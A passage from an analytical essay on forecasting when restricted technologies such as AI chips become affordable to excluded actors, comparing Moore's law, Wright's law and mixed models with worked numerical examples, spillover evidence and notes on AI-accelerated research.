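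The same paper offers another explanation: researchers may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected computation to keep growing. If chips were restricted, they would have reason to look for methods that work well with few of them, much like the learning by necessity that Ilzetzki found in wartime aircraft plants. If this explanation is right, the historical link between computation and efficiency would exaggerate how much a chip control slows progress.

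Excluded developers also benefit only from methods they can learn about. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models smaller developers catching up with the leaders and assumes that everyone shares improvements in hardware and algorithms. According to the paper, catching up could take much longer if leading companies keep their methods secret, but smaller developers would still catch up eventually as long as some shared progress continues. A forecast for outsiders based on a leading company's cost trend may therefore be too early.

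### What would count as experience

The AI price studies measure the decline per quarter or per year, as Moore's law does. To use Wright's law instead, a forecaster has to choose a measure of AI developers' cumulative experience, such as chips made, tokens produced, training computation or research effort. These grow at different rates.

To show how much the choice matters, the table uses Sahal's identity to divide Epoch's and Zhu's rates of decline by three possible growth rates of experience. It assumes that each cumulative total grows as fast as its yearly figure, which is true after a long period of steady growth.

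| Possible measure of experience | Growth in a year | Exponent with Epoch's rate | Exponent with Zhu's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity in 8-bit operations | 2.6-fold | 2.7 | 0.53 |
| Training computation of notable models | 4.1-fold | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| Capacity for running AI agents | 4.6-fold | 1.7 | 0.33 |

The exponents range from 0.33 to 2.7, which correspond to learning rates of 21 to 84 percent. All three values based on Epoch's rate are above 1, which for milk was a sign that something other than production was lowering the cost. The values based on Zhu's rate are similar to those of ordinary manufactured goods, but that doesn't make them more likely to reflect learning.

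None of these measures fits all the ways AI gets cheaper. Chipmakers learn to make better chips by making them. Companies that serve models can learn from customer traffic how to run them more efficiently, so tokens may be the right measure of that learning. Better training methods come from experiments, and a count of experiments would have to include the failed ones that nobody publishes.

The predicted effect of a restriction also depends on the measure of experience used. Suppose a control on chips cuts the yearly growth of capacity from 2.6-fold to 1.6-fold, halving its logarithmic growth rate. If chips are the right measure for the whole decline, Epoch's 13-fold yearly fall in running costs would slow to 3.6-fold. If research is the right measure and researchers already have enough chips for their experiments, the fall would continue at 13-fold. A hundredfold fall would take 3.6 years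 in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

A researcher could apply Nordhaus's method and give each kind of experience its own exponent, but the records are short and all the kinds have grown quickly at the same time. Their effects would be hard to separate in a regression, as the effects of experience and time were for Nordhaus.

### When AI does the research

Research effort may also be growing faster than before because AI now does some of the work. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated this question at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and described the investigation in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing and staffing records, and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.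 The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI.

Mowshowitz (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lorica reports that estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and that the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

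METR's team was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. This weakens the idea that progress simply follows computation. Such divergence between progress and computation could also eventually help researchers distinguish between the possible measures of experience.

METR measured how fast the best models were improving, not how fast a fixed capability was getting cheaper. If algorithmic savings also came twice as fast, the threefold yearly decline in *The Price of Progress* would become ninefold, and the total decline would rise from between 5- and 10-fold to between 15- and 30-fold. But Zhu's index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026, when this acceleration had probably already begun. Companies may use faster research to build more capable models before making existing capabilities cheaper, and posted prices may change later than costs.

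The acceleration could also continue. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if it compounds, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. To see what compounding would do to a cost forecast, suppose that running costs now fall 13-fold a year and that the rate, in logarithms, doubles every year. The total fall after t years is then

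exp[2.56 × (2ᵗ − 1)/ln 2]

A hundredfold fall would take 14 months instead of 22, and a ten-thousandfold fall 22 months instead of 43. Moore's law with a constant m would therefore give dates that are too late, and the error would grow with the horizon. But Epoch also found that each level's decline slows with age, which would make the dates too early, so it isn't clear whether a constant rate would be too slow or too fast.

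A shortage of chips could stop the acceleration from compounding, because AI systems need chips to do research and researchers need them to test ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that if algorithms help only when there is enough computation to use them, even a sudden leap in their quality would have a limited effect until developers had more chips. A control on chips would then slow progress more as AI took over more of the research, and a forecast that treated algorithmic progress as an exogenous trend would underestimate the delay.

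## Forecasting the end of a restriction under each law

The delay a restriction provides depends on which law describes the technology, and the difference can be large, as the following example shows. The numbers are hypothetical, but the rates are close to those Lafond and colleagues measured for transistors.

Excluded actors can afford the capability once its unit cost has fallen 100-fold. Before the restriction, cost falls at a rate of 0.50 a year in natural logarithms (39 percent a year), while cumulative production grows at 0.60 (82 percent a year). The logarithm of 100 is 4.61, so Moore's law gives

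T = 4.61/0.50 = 9.2 years

Sahal's identity gives a Wright's law exponent of w = 0.50/0.60 = 0.833, which corresponds to a learning rate of 44 percent. A hundredfold fall in cost then requires cumulative production to grow by a factor of 100^(1/0.833), or 251. This takes ln 251/0.60 = 9.2 years if cumulative production grows at a rate of 0.60 a year. Without a restriction, the two laws give the same forecast.

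### Halving the growth of production

Suppose a restriction cuts the growth of cumulative production from 0.60 to 0.30 a year. Under Moore's law, cost still falls at 0.50 a year and reaches the threshold in 9.2 years, so the restriction causes no delay. Under Wright's law, cost falls at 0.833 × 0.30 = 0.25 a year and reaches the threshold in 4.61/0.25 = 18.4 years, a delay of 9.2 years.

A third forecast splits the original decline equally between an exogenous trend and experience, roughly the division that Lafond and colleagues found in wartime production. In Nordhaus's combined law, the trend is then h = 0.25 a year and the experience exponent is v = 0.25/0.60 = 0.417. After the restriction, cost falls at

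m = 0.25 + 0.417 × 0.30 = 0.375

a year and reaches the threshold in 4.61/0.375 = 12.3 years. The restriction buys 3.1 years, only a third of what it buys under Wright's law. The trend and experience each supply half of the decline, but the wait depends on the inverse of the total rate, so even a partial trend shortens it a great deal.

One formula covers all three forecasts. Let T₀ be the wait without a restriction, x the exogenous share of the original decline, and k the fraction of production growth that survives the restriction. Then

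T = T₀ / [x + (1 − x)k]

Setting x to 1 gives Moore's law, and setting it to 0 gives Wright's. The formula does not include the learning rate, so a regulator who knows the past trend in cost needs only x and k. The wartime estimates of x ran from about a third to 60 percent. With k at one half, the delay is 4.6 years at the low estimate and 2.3 years at the high one.

A restriction that ends before the cost reaches the threshold causes a shorter delay. If it lasts D years, the delay is D(1 − x)(1 − k). A five-year restriction that halves growth therefore delays the threshold date by two and a half years under Wright's law and by one and a quarter under the equal mix. Both figures assume that production afterwards grows only at its old rate. If buyers instead make up all their postponed purchases, cumulative production returns to its old path and the restriction causes no lasting delay under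 Wright's law.

### Freezing output and cutting it once

Suppose instead that the restriction freezes yearly output at its starting level. Cumulative production was growing at 0.60 a year, so that level is 0.60 Z₀, and from then on

Z = Z₀(1 + 0.60t)

Under Wright's law, cost reaches the threshold when 1 + 0.60T = 251, which gives T = 250/0.60, or 417 years. The time bought is over 400 years. Under the equal mix, T has to satisfy

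0.25T + 0.417 ln(1 + 0.60T) = 4.61

The equation has no simple solution, but trial and error gives 14.6 years. Over that time, the trend lowers log cost by 3.65 and experience lowers it by 0.95. The freeze therefore delays the end of the restriction by 5.4 years. Under Moore's law, the restriction still ends after 9.2 years, so the freeze causes no delay.

Regulators should not plan on a 417-year wait, because that figure assumes the exogenous trend is exactly zero. If even a tenth of the original decline were exogenous, the wait under a freeze would be only 43 years.

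A restriction can also cut output once without slowing its later growth. If yearly output drops by half and then keeps growing at 0.60 a year, Wright's law forecasts 10.4 years, a delay of just 14 months.

| Restriction | Moore's law | Wright's law | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 years | 9.2 years | 9.2 years |
| Output halved once, then growing as before | 9.2 years | 10.4 years | 9.8 years |
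| Growth of cumulative production halved | 9.2 years | 18.4 years | 12.3 years |
| Output frozen | 9.2 years | 417 years | 14.6 years |

Halving the growth rate of cumulative production is a far more severe restriction than halving output. Holding that rate at 0.30 requires output to fall by half at once and then grow at half its old rate. By year 9.2, producers would be making only 3 percent of what they would have made without the restriction, a reduction few export controls achieve.

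If a control permanently removes a share s of output while the rest grows as before, the delay under Wright's law is about −ln(1 − s)/r. In the example, removing a tenth of output causes a delay of two months, and removing nine tenths causes a delay of 3.8 years. A regulator who expects a control to cause a ten-year delay therefore has to explain what will stop the remaining producers from growing.

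### The chance that cost has reached the threshold

Farmer and Lafond warn that a single forecast date can be dangerous when the uncertainty is large. Suppose that yearly noise in log cost has a standard deviation of 0.24, the value they found for transistors, and that the forecaster has ten yearly changes to work with. Their error formula gives a standard deviation at the baseline date of

0.24 √(9.2 + 9.2²/10) = 1.0

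in log cost. At 0.50 a year, that is two years of progress either way.

To find the chance that cost is below the threshold in year t, divide the expected distance past the threshold by the standard deviation for that year:

z = (0.50t − 4.61) / [0.24 √(t + t²/10)]

The forecaster then looks up z in Student's t-distribution, which resembles the normal curve but has fatter tails. Farmer and Lafond use it because the forecaster has to estimate the size of the noise from the same few data points. Ten yearly changes give nine degrees of freedom, which determine how fat the tails are.

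| Years from now | Chance that cost is below the threshold |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 3% |
| 7 | 11% |
| 8 | 26% |
| 9.2 | 50% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 12 | 86% |
| 15 | 96% |

The chance that cost is below the threshold reaches 10 percent after 6.9 years and 90 percent after 12.8. With Farmer and Lafond's correction for correlated shocks, it reaches 10 percent after 6.4 years. Cost can also dip below the threshold and rise again, and an excluded actor may need only one year of low cost to buy the technology. Allowing for such dips raises the probabilities by at most about two percentage points.

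The threshold, which is the excluded actors' budget, may also change over time. Farmer and Lafond give a formula for the chance that one technology becomes cheaper than another, and it also works with the budget in place of the second technology's cost. The forecaster takes the difference between the two trends and adds their variances. If the budget doubles every ten years, the median time in the example falls from 9.2 years to 8.1. Uncertainty about the budget widens the range of dates without moving the median.

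A cautious regulator plans on an early date because being late usually does more harm than being early. Suppose other safeguards have to be ready when the restriction stops working. If each year without protection does nine times as much harm as each year of unnecessary preparation, the expected harm is smallest when the regulator prepares for the date by which there is a 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent, chance that the restriction has already stopped working. In the example, that is 6.9 years rather than 9.2. If the two errors were equally harmful, the median would be the right date.

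The regulator can have the safeguards ready by year seven and still keep the restriction until actual prices are low enough that it no longer works. Preparing early is not a reason to lift the restriction early, because in year seven there is still an 89 percent chance that cost is above the threshold and the restriction is having an effect.

The restriction delays the 10 percent date, but by less than it delays the median. When it halves production growth, the 10 percent date is 12.9 years under Wright's law and 9.0 under the equal mix. A regulator who plans on those dates gains 6.0 years under Wright's law or 2.1 under the equal mix, compared with 9.2 or 3.1 at the median. Even these gains are somewhat too large, because the calculation assumes that the regulator knows exactly how much production will slow and how the cost decline divides between trend and experience.

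Not knowing which law is right also favors an earlier date. Suppose a regulator gives each of the three forecasts a one-third chance of being correct. The right way to combine them is to average their probabilities that cost is below the threshold in each year. That average reaches 10 percent after about eight years, whereas the average of the three median dates is 13.3 years. At eight years, Moore's law alone gives a probability of 26 percent. The possibility that Wright's law is right therefore moves the cautious date by only about a year.

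### How much production the restriction reaches

To choose between the forecasts, a regulator can start by estimating the share of world production that the restriction will remove after other buyers and producers respond. If that share is a tenth or less and the rest of production keeps growing, even Wright's law predicts a delay of only two months in the example. Moore's law is then good enough, and the regulator doesn't need to settle what causes costs to fall.

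A restriction can still delay the excluded actors in this case by making them pay more than everyone else, for example to smugglers. If their price is always j times the world price, they reach the threshold (ln j)/m years later. In the example, the delay is 1.4 years if they pay double and 4.6 years if they pay ten times as much. This delay doesn't require any change in production, so it also occurs under Moore's law.

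A worldwide restriction, by contrast, leaves no outside producers to fill the gap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft treaty that would restrict AI research and monitor AI chips. It says monitoring the chips is feasible largely because their manufacture is complex and centralized today. If a few firms in a few countries make nearly all of a product, a restriction could slow production growth enough for the two laws to give very different dates. The forecast would then depend on how long manufacturing stayed centralized, because new producers outside the agreement would restore some of the growth.

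Civilian demand can lower the cost of a restricted product if it contains parts that millions of other people buy. In the 1990s, export limits on fast computers hardly affected the market for the processors inside them. The forecaster should therefore count production of the component, not of the restricted product. Any special assembly or software needs a separate forecast, because civilian sales may not make it cheaper.

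### Whether excluded producers share what others learn

Excluded actors who make the technology themselves may still learn from producers elsewhere. The best evidence comes from *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994), which studied seven generations of memory chips using quarterly data on each firm's shipments from 1974 to 1992. Cost fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of experience. Firms learned three times as much from a unit of their own output as from a unit made by another firm, and they learned as much from a unit made abroad as from one made by another firm in their own country.

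Experience making one generation of memory chips helped little in making the next. Irwin and Klenow found marginally significant carry-over in only two of the seven generations. Firms that had missed one generation could therefore enter at the next without a large handicap.

Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, studied chips other than memory, using 17,089 survey responses from buyers between 2004 and 2019. They treated each country as one producer and measured its experience with a given generation of chips as approximately

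experience = own output + 0.18 × own output of other generations + 0.14 × other countries' output of the same generation

A producer thus learns about a seventh as much from a unit made abroad as from one of its own. But the rest of the world has often made more than seven times as much as any one country, so a producer can learn more from foreign production in total. Experience also carried over between generations of chips, unlike in the memory study. A control that keeps a country from making one generation could therefore handicap it in the next.

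Goldberg and colleagues estimated a learning rate of 4.5 percent when they counted only a producer's own output of the same generation, and 22 percent when they added both kinds of spillover. China and other late entrants started at lower prices than the leaders, and their prices then fell more slowly, so a curve fitted to their output alone shows little learning. Goldberg and colleagues attribute part of the low starting price to knowledge from abroad. They could not rule out that China subsidized early production, although late entrants elsewhere followed the same pattern.

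With Goldberg and colleagues' exponent of 0.36, a newcomer that learns from a single foreign leader starts at about twice the leader's cost. Without that knowledge, it would have to make 14 percent as many chips as the leader has made to reach the same cost. Goldberg and colleagues think this knowledge spreads through buyers, equipment suppliers, licenses and engineers who move between firms. Firms and governments can cut many of these links, so a control on knowledge might cause a delay that a control on finished chips would not.

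Some production experience is hard to transfer, even between willing partners. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes falling costs to deliberate efforts to raise the share of working chips, rather than to production volume alone. Some of the knowledge gained this way is specific to the place where engineers developed the process, and firms lose it when they move the process elsewhere. An excluded producer with stolen plans may therefore still have to repeat part of the learning.

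In the example, suppose the excluded countries make a fifth of world output and production on both sides keeps growing at its old rate. Both sides keep the experience they shared before the restriction. Under Wright's law, the excluded countries reach the threshold 2.7 years late if they learn only from their own production afterward. If they still learn 14 percent as much from each foreign unit as from one of their own, the delay is 1.9 years.

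Helveston, He and Davidson (2022) made this kind of calculation for solar modules in *Quantifying the cost savings of global solar photovoltaic supply chains*. They fitted learning curves to module prices in China, Germany and the United States, allowing for the price of silicon. They estimated that if each country had gradually stopped learning from installations abroad over ten years, starting in 2006 (2007 in China), modules in 2020 would have cost 54 percent more in China, 83 percent more in Germany and 107 percent more in the United States. At the long-run decline of about 0.12 a year in the natural log of price, those gaps equal delays of roughly four to six years.

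The same split would have less effect if it started later. Helveston and colleagues projected that a split starting in 2020 would raise 2030 prices by 20 to 30 percent (corrected in 2023 from 20 to 25 percent), equivalent to a delay of about two years. The effect is smaller because the three countries already shared a large stock of experience by 2020, and because the projections assume slower growth than in the past. A regulator should therefore expect dividing a mature industry to have less effect than dividing a young one.

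These solar figures illustrate Wright's law but don't test it, because the model assumes that experience lowers costs. The model also keeps installations the same even when modules become more expensive, and it assumes that each country could build its own complete industry, which Helveston and colleagues consider unrealistic. They therefore think their results probably underestimate the future cost of strict national production.

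### Whether anyone has counted production

Wright's law is of little use if nobody knows how much producers have made or will make. Farmer and Lafond's early work suggested that production departs from steady exponential growth more often than cost does, and they had no good way of estimating the error in a production forecast. That error can easily be larger than the error in the cost trend. If a regulator in the example can say only that production growth under the restriction will be between 0.20 and 0.40 a year, the date forecast by Wright's law could be anywhere from 14 to 28 years away.

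A regulator without good production data can still use the formula with x and k to set bounds on when the technology will become cheap. Moore's law gives the earliest date, and Wright's law, with the largest plausible cut in growth, gives the latest. If the restriction is justified even at the earliest date, more data would not change the decision. If it is justified only at the latest date, the case for it depends on an estimate of production that nobody can check.

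If a restriction removes little production, the regulator can use Moore's law, with a higher price for excluded buyers where one applies. If it removes a lot, the regulator also has to find out who learns from whom and whether production records exist. Good records from years when output changed unevenly can support an estimate of x for that product. Without them, an equal mix of the two laws is a reasonable central case, and Moore's law gives the cautious date.

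### A component, a specialized machine and a program

If an export control blocks sales to one country of a graphics chip that consumers buy around the world, most production continues, and when chips are scarce, other buyers take the blocked ones. Moore's law therefore suits this case, and the control delays excluded buyers by raising the price they pay.

Data-center chips are a harder case because AI developers now account for much of the demand. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes fast growth in these chips' performance, driven by demand from companies and countries competing to build the best models. As long as these buyers take the chips that excluded buyers would have bought, the controls barely slow production. A worldwide limit on AI computing would slow it more, because it would remove the demand that funds new chips.

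If one firm builds a machine for a few government laboratories and no civilian product shares its main parts, a restriction could cover nearly all production, and outsiders may have to start their own learning curve from the first unit. This case is the closest to Wright's original setting of one model built in one plant. If the firm has built 20 machines at a learning rate of 20 percent, a newcomer with the same curve but no shared knowledge would pay 2.6 times as much for its first machine as the firm paid for its twentieth. The newcomer would have to build 20 machines to match that cost.

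For this machine, the equal mix is a better central forecast than Wright's law alone. The machine's electronics and materials may keep getting cheaper even if orders fall, and a firm that starts later can buy them at the lower price. The records are also likely to be short, and with so few units, one redesign can change the apparent learning rate. If the restriction stops production, the firm may lose skills, and neither law accounts for that loss.

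Software needs a different forecast because copying a finished program costs almost nothing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts how encryption methods spread through academic publications and open-source software, and how the United States had largely dismantled its export controls on them by 2000. Once a program is public, an excluded actor pays only for a computer that can run it. The forecaster should apply Moore's law to the computer and estimate separately when someone will publish, steal or rewrite the program.

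Estimating the risk of a leak may matter more than forecasting the cost. If the program has a 20 percent chance of leaking each year, the chance of a leak within seven years is 79 percent. In the example, the chance that the cost reaches the threshold in that time is 11 percent. A regulator who forecast only the cost would badly overestimate how long the restriction would last.

A company that sells access to a program without giving out copies can keep control for longer. *Sovereign by necessity?* contrasts the old controls on machines and blueprints with a directive of June 2026 that restricted access to a running AI service. Excluded users have to build a rival system or obtain the model itself. Forecasting when they could build a rival requires an estimate of what it would cost to develop an equally capable model, including research and training as well as chips.

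### The case for each forecast

Moore's law needs only a record of costs, and it did almost as well as Wright's law in the large hindcasts. In the example, it also gives the earliest date under any restriction that slows production, which suits a regulator worried about being late. But it cannot help someone decide whether to impose the restriction, because it assumes that cutting production does not affect how fast costs fall.

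If experience does lower costs, Wright's law can turn a planned cut in output into a forecast of the date when the technology becomes cheap. A government that wants a restriction has an incentive to choose this law, because it makes the benefit look larger than any other forecast in the example does.

The equal mix avoids both extremes and is supported by the wartime evidence. But it is an assumption for any industry other than American war production, so a regulator should show how the forecast date changes when the exogenous share is one third or two thirds.

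A substitute technology can make all three forecasts wrong. Suppose another way of achieving the same capability costs ten times as much today, but its cost falls at a rate of 0.80 a year. It needs a thousandfold fall and reaches the threshold in 6.91/0.80 = 8.6 years, before any of the dates in the example. If its cost falls at 0.60 a year, it reaches the threshold in 11.5 years. The restriction that seemed to cause a delay of 9.2 years under Wright's law then causes a delay of only 2.3 years.

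The restriction may itself encourage the substitute. Helveston and colleagues discuss the argument that cheap silicon panels crowded out thin-film solar cells, another design that might have become even cheaper. They also cite a 2010 study by Fuchs and Kirchain, who found that moving optoelectronics manufacturing to East Asia made the existing technology so cheap that firms largely abandoned promising alternatives. By the same reasoning, a control that keeps the leading technology expensive makes it easier for alternatives to compete.

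*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites several studies of this problem in chip controls. Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch warned in 2024 that Chinese firms were removing controlled American parts from their products or designing around them, which could make the controls less effective over time. They also warned that lost sales could leave American firms with less money for research. Schumacher, however, found no harm to innovation across thirty firms. The evidence for substitution is therefore stronger than the evidence that controls slow the leading firms.

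A regulator can reduce the problem by forecasting every known way of reaching the same level of performance, because each additional way raises the chance that one becomes cheap early. If two independent technologies each have an 11 percent chance of reaching the threshold by year seven, the chance that at least one does is about 20 percent. The draft treaty on superintelligence similarly does not limit its restrictions to machine learning, because another approach to AI might catch up. Neither law can forecast when an approach will become cheap if it has no record of costs or production yet.
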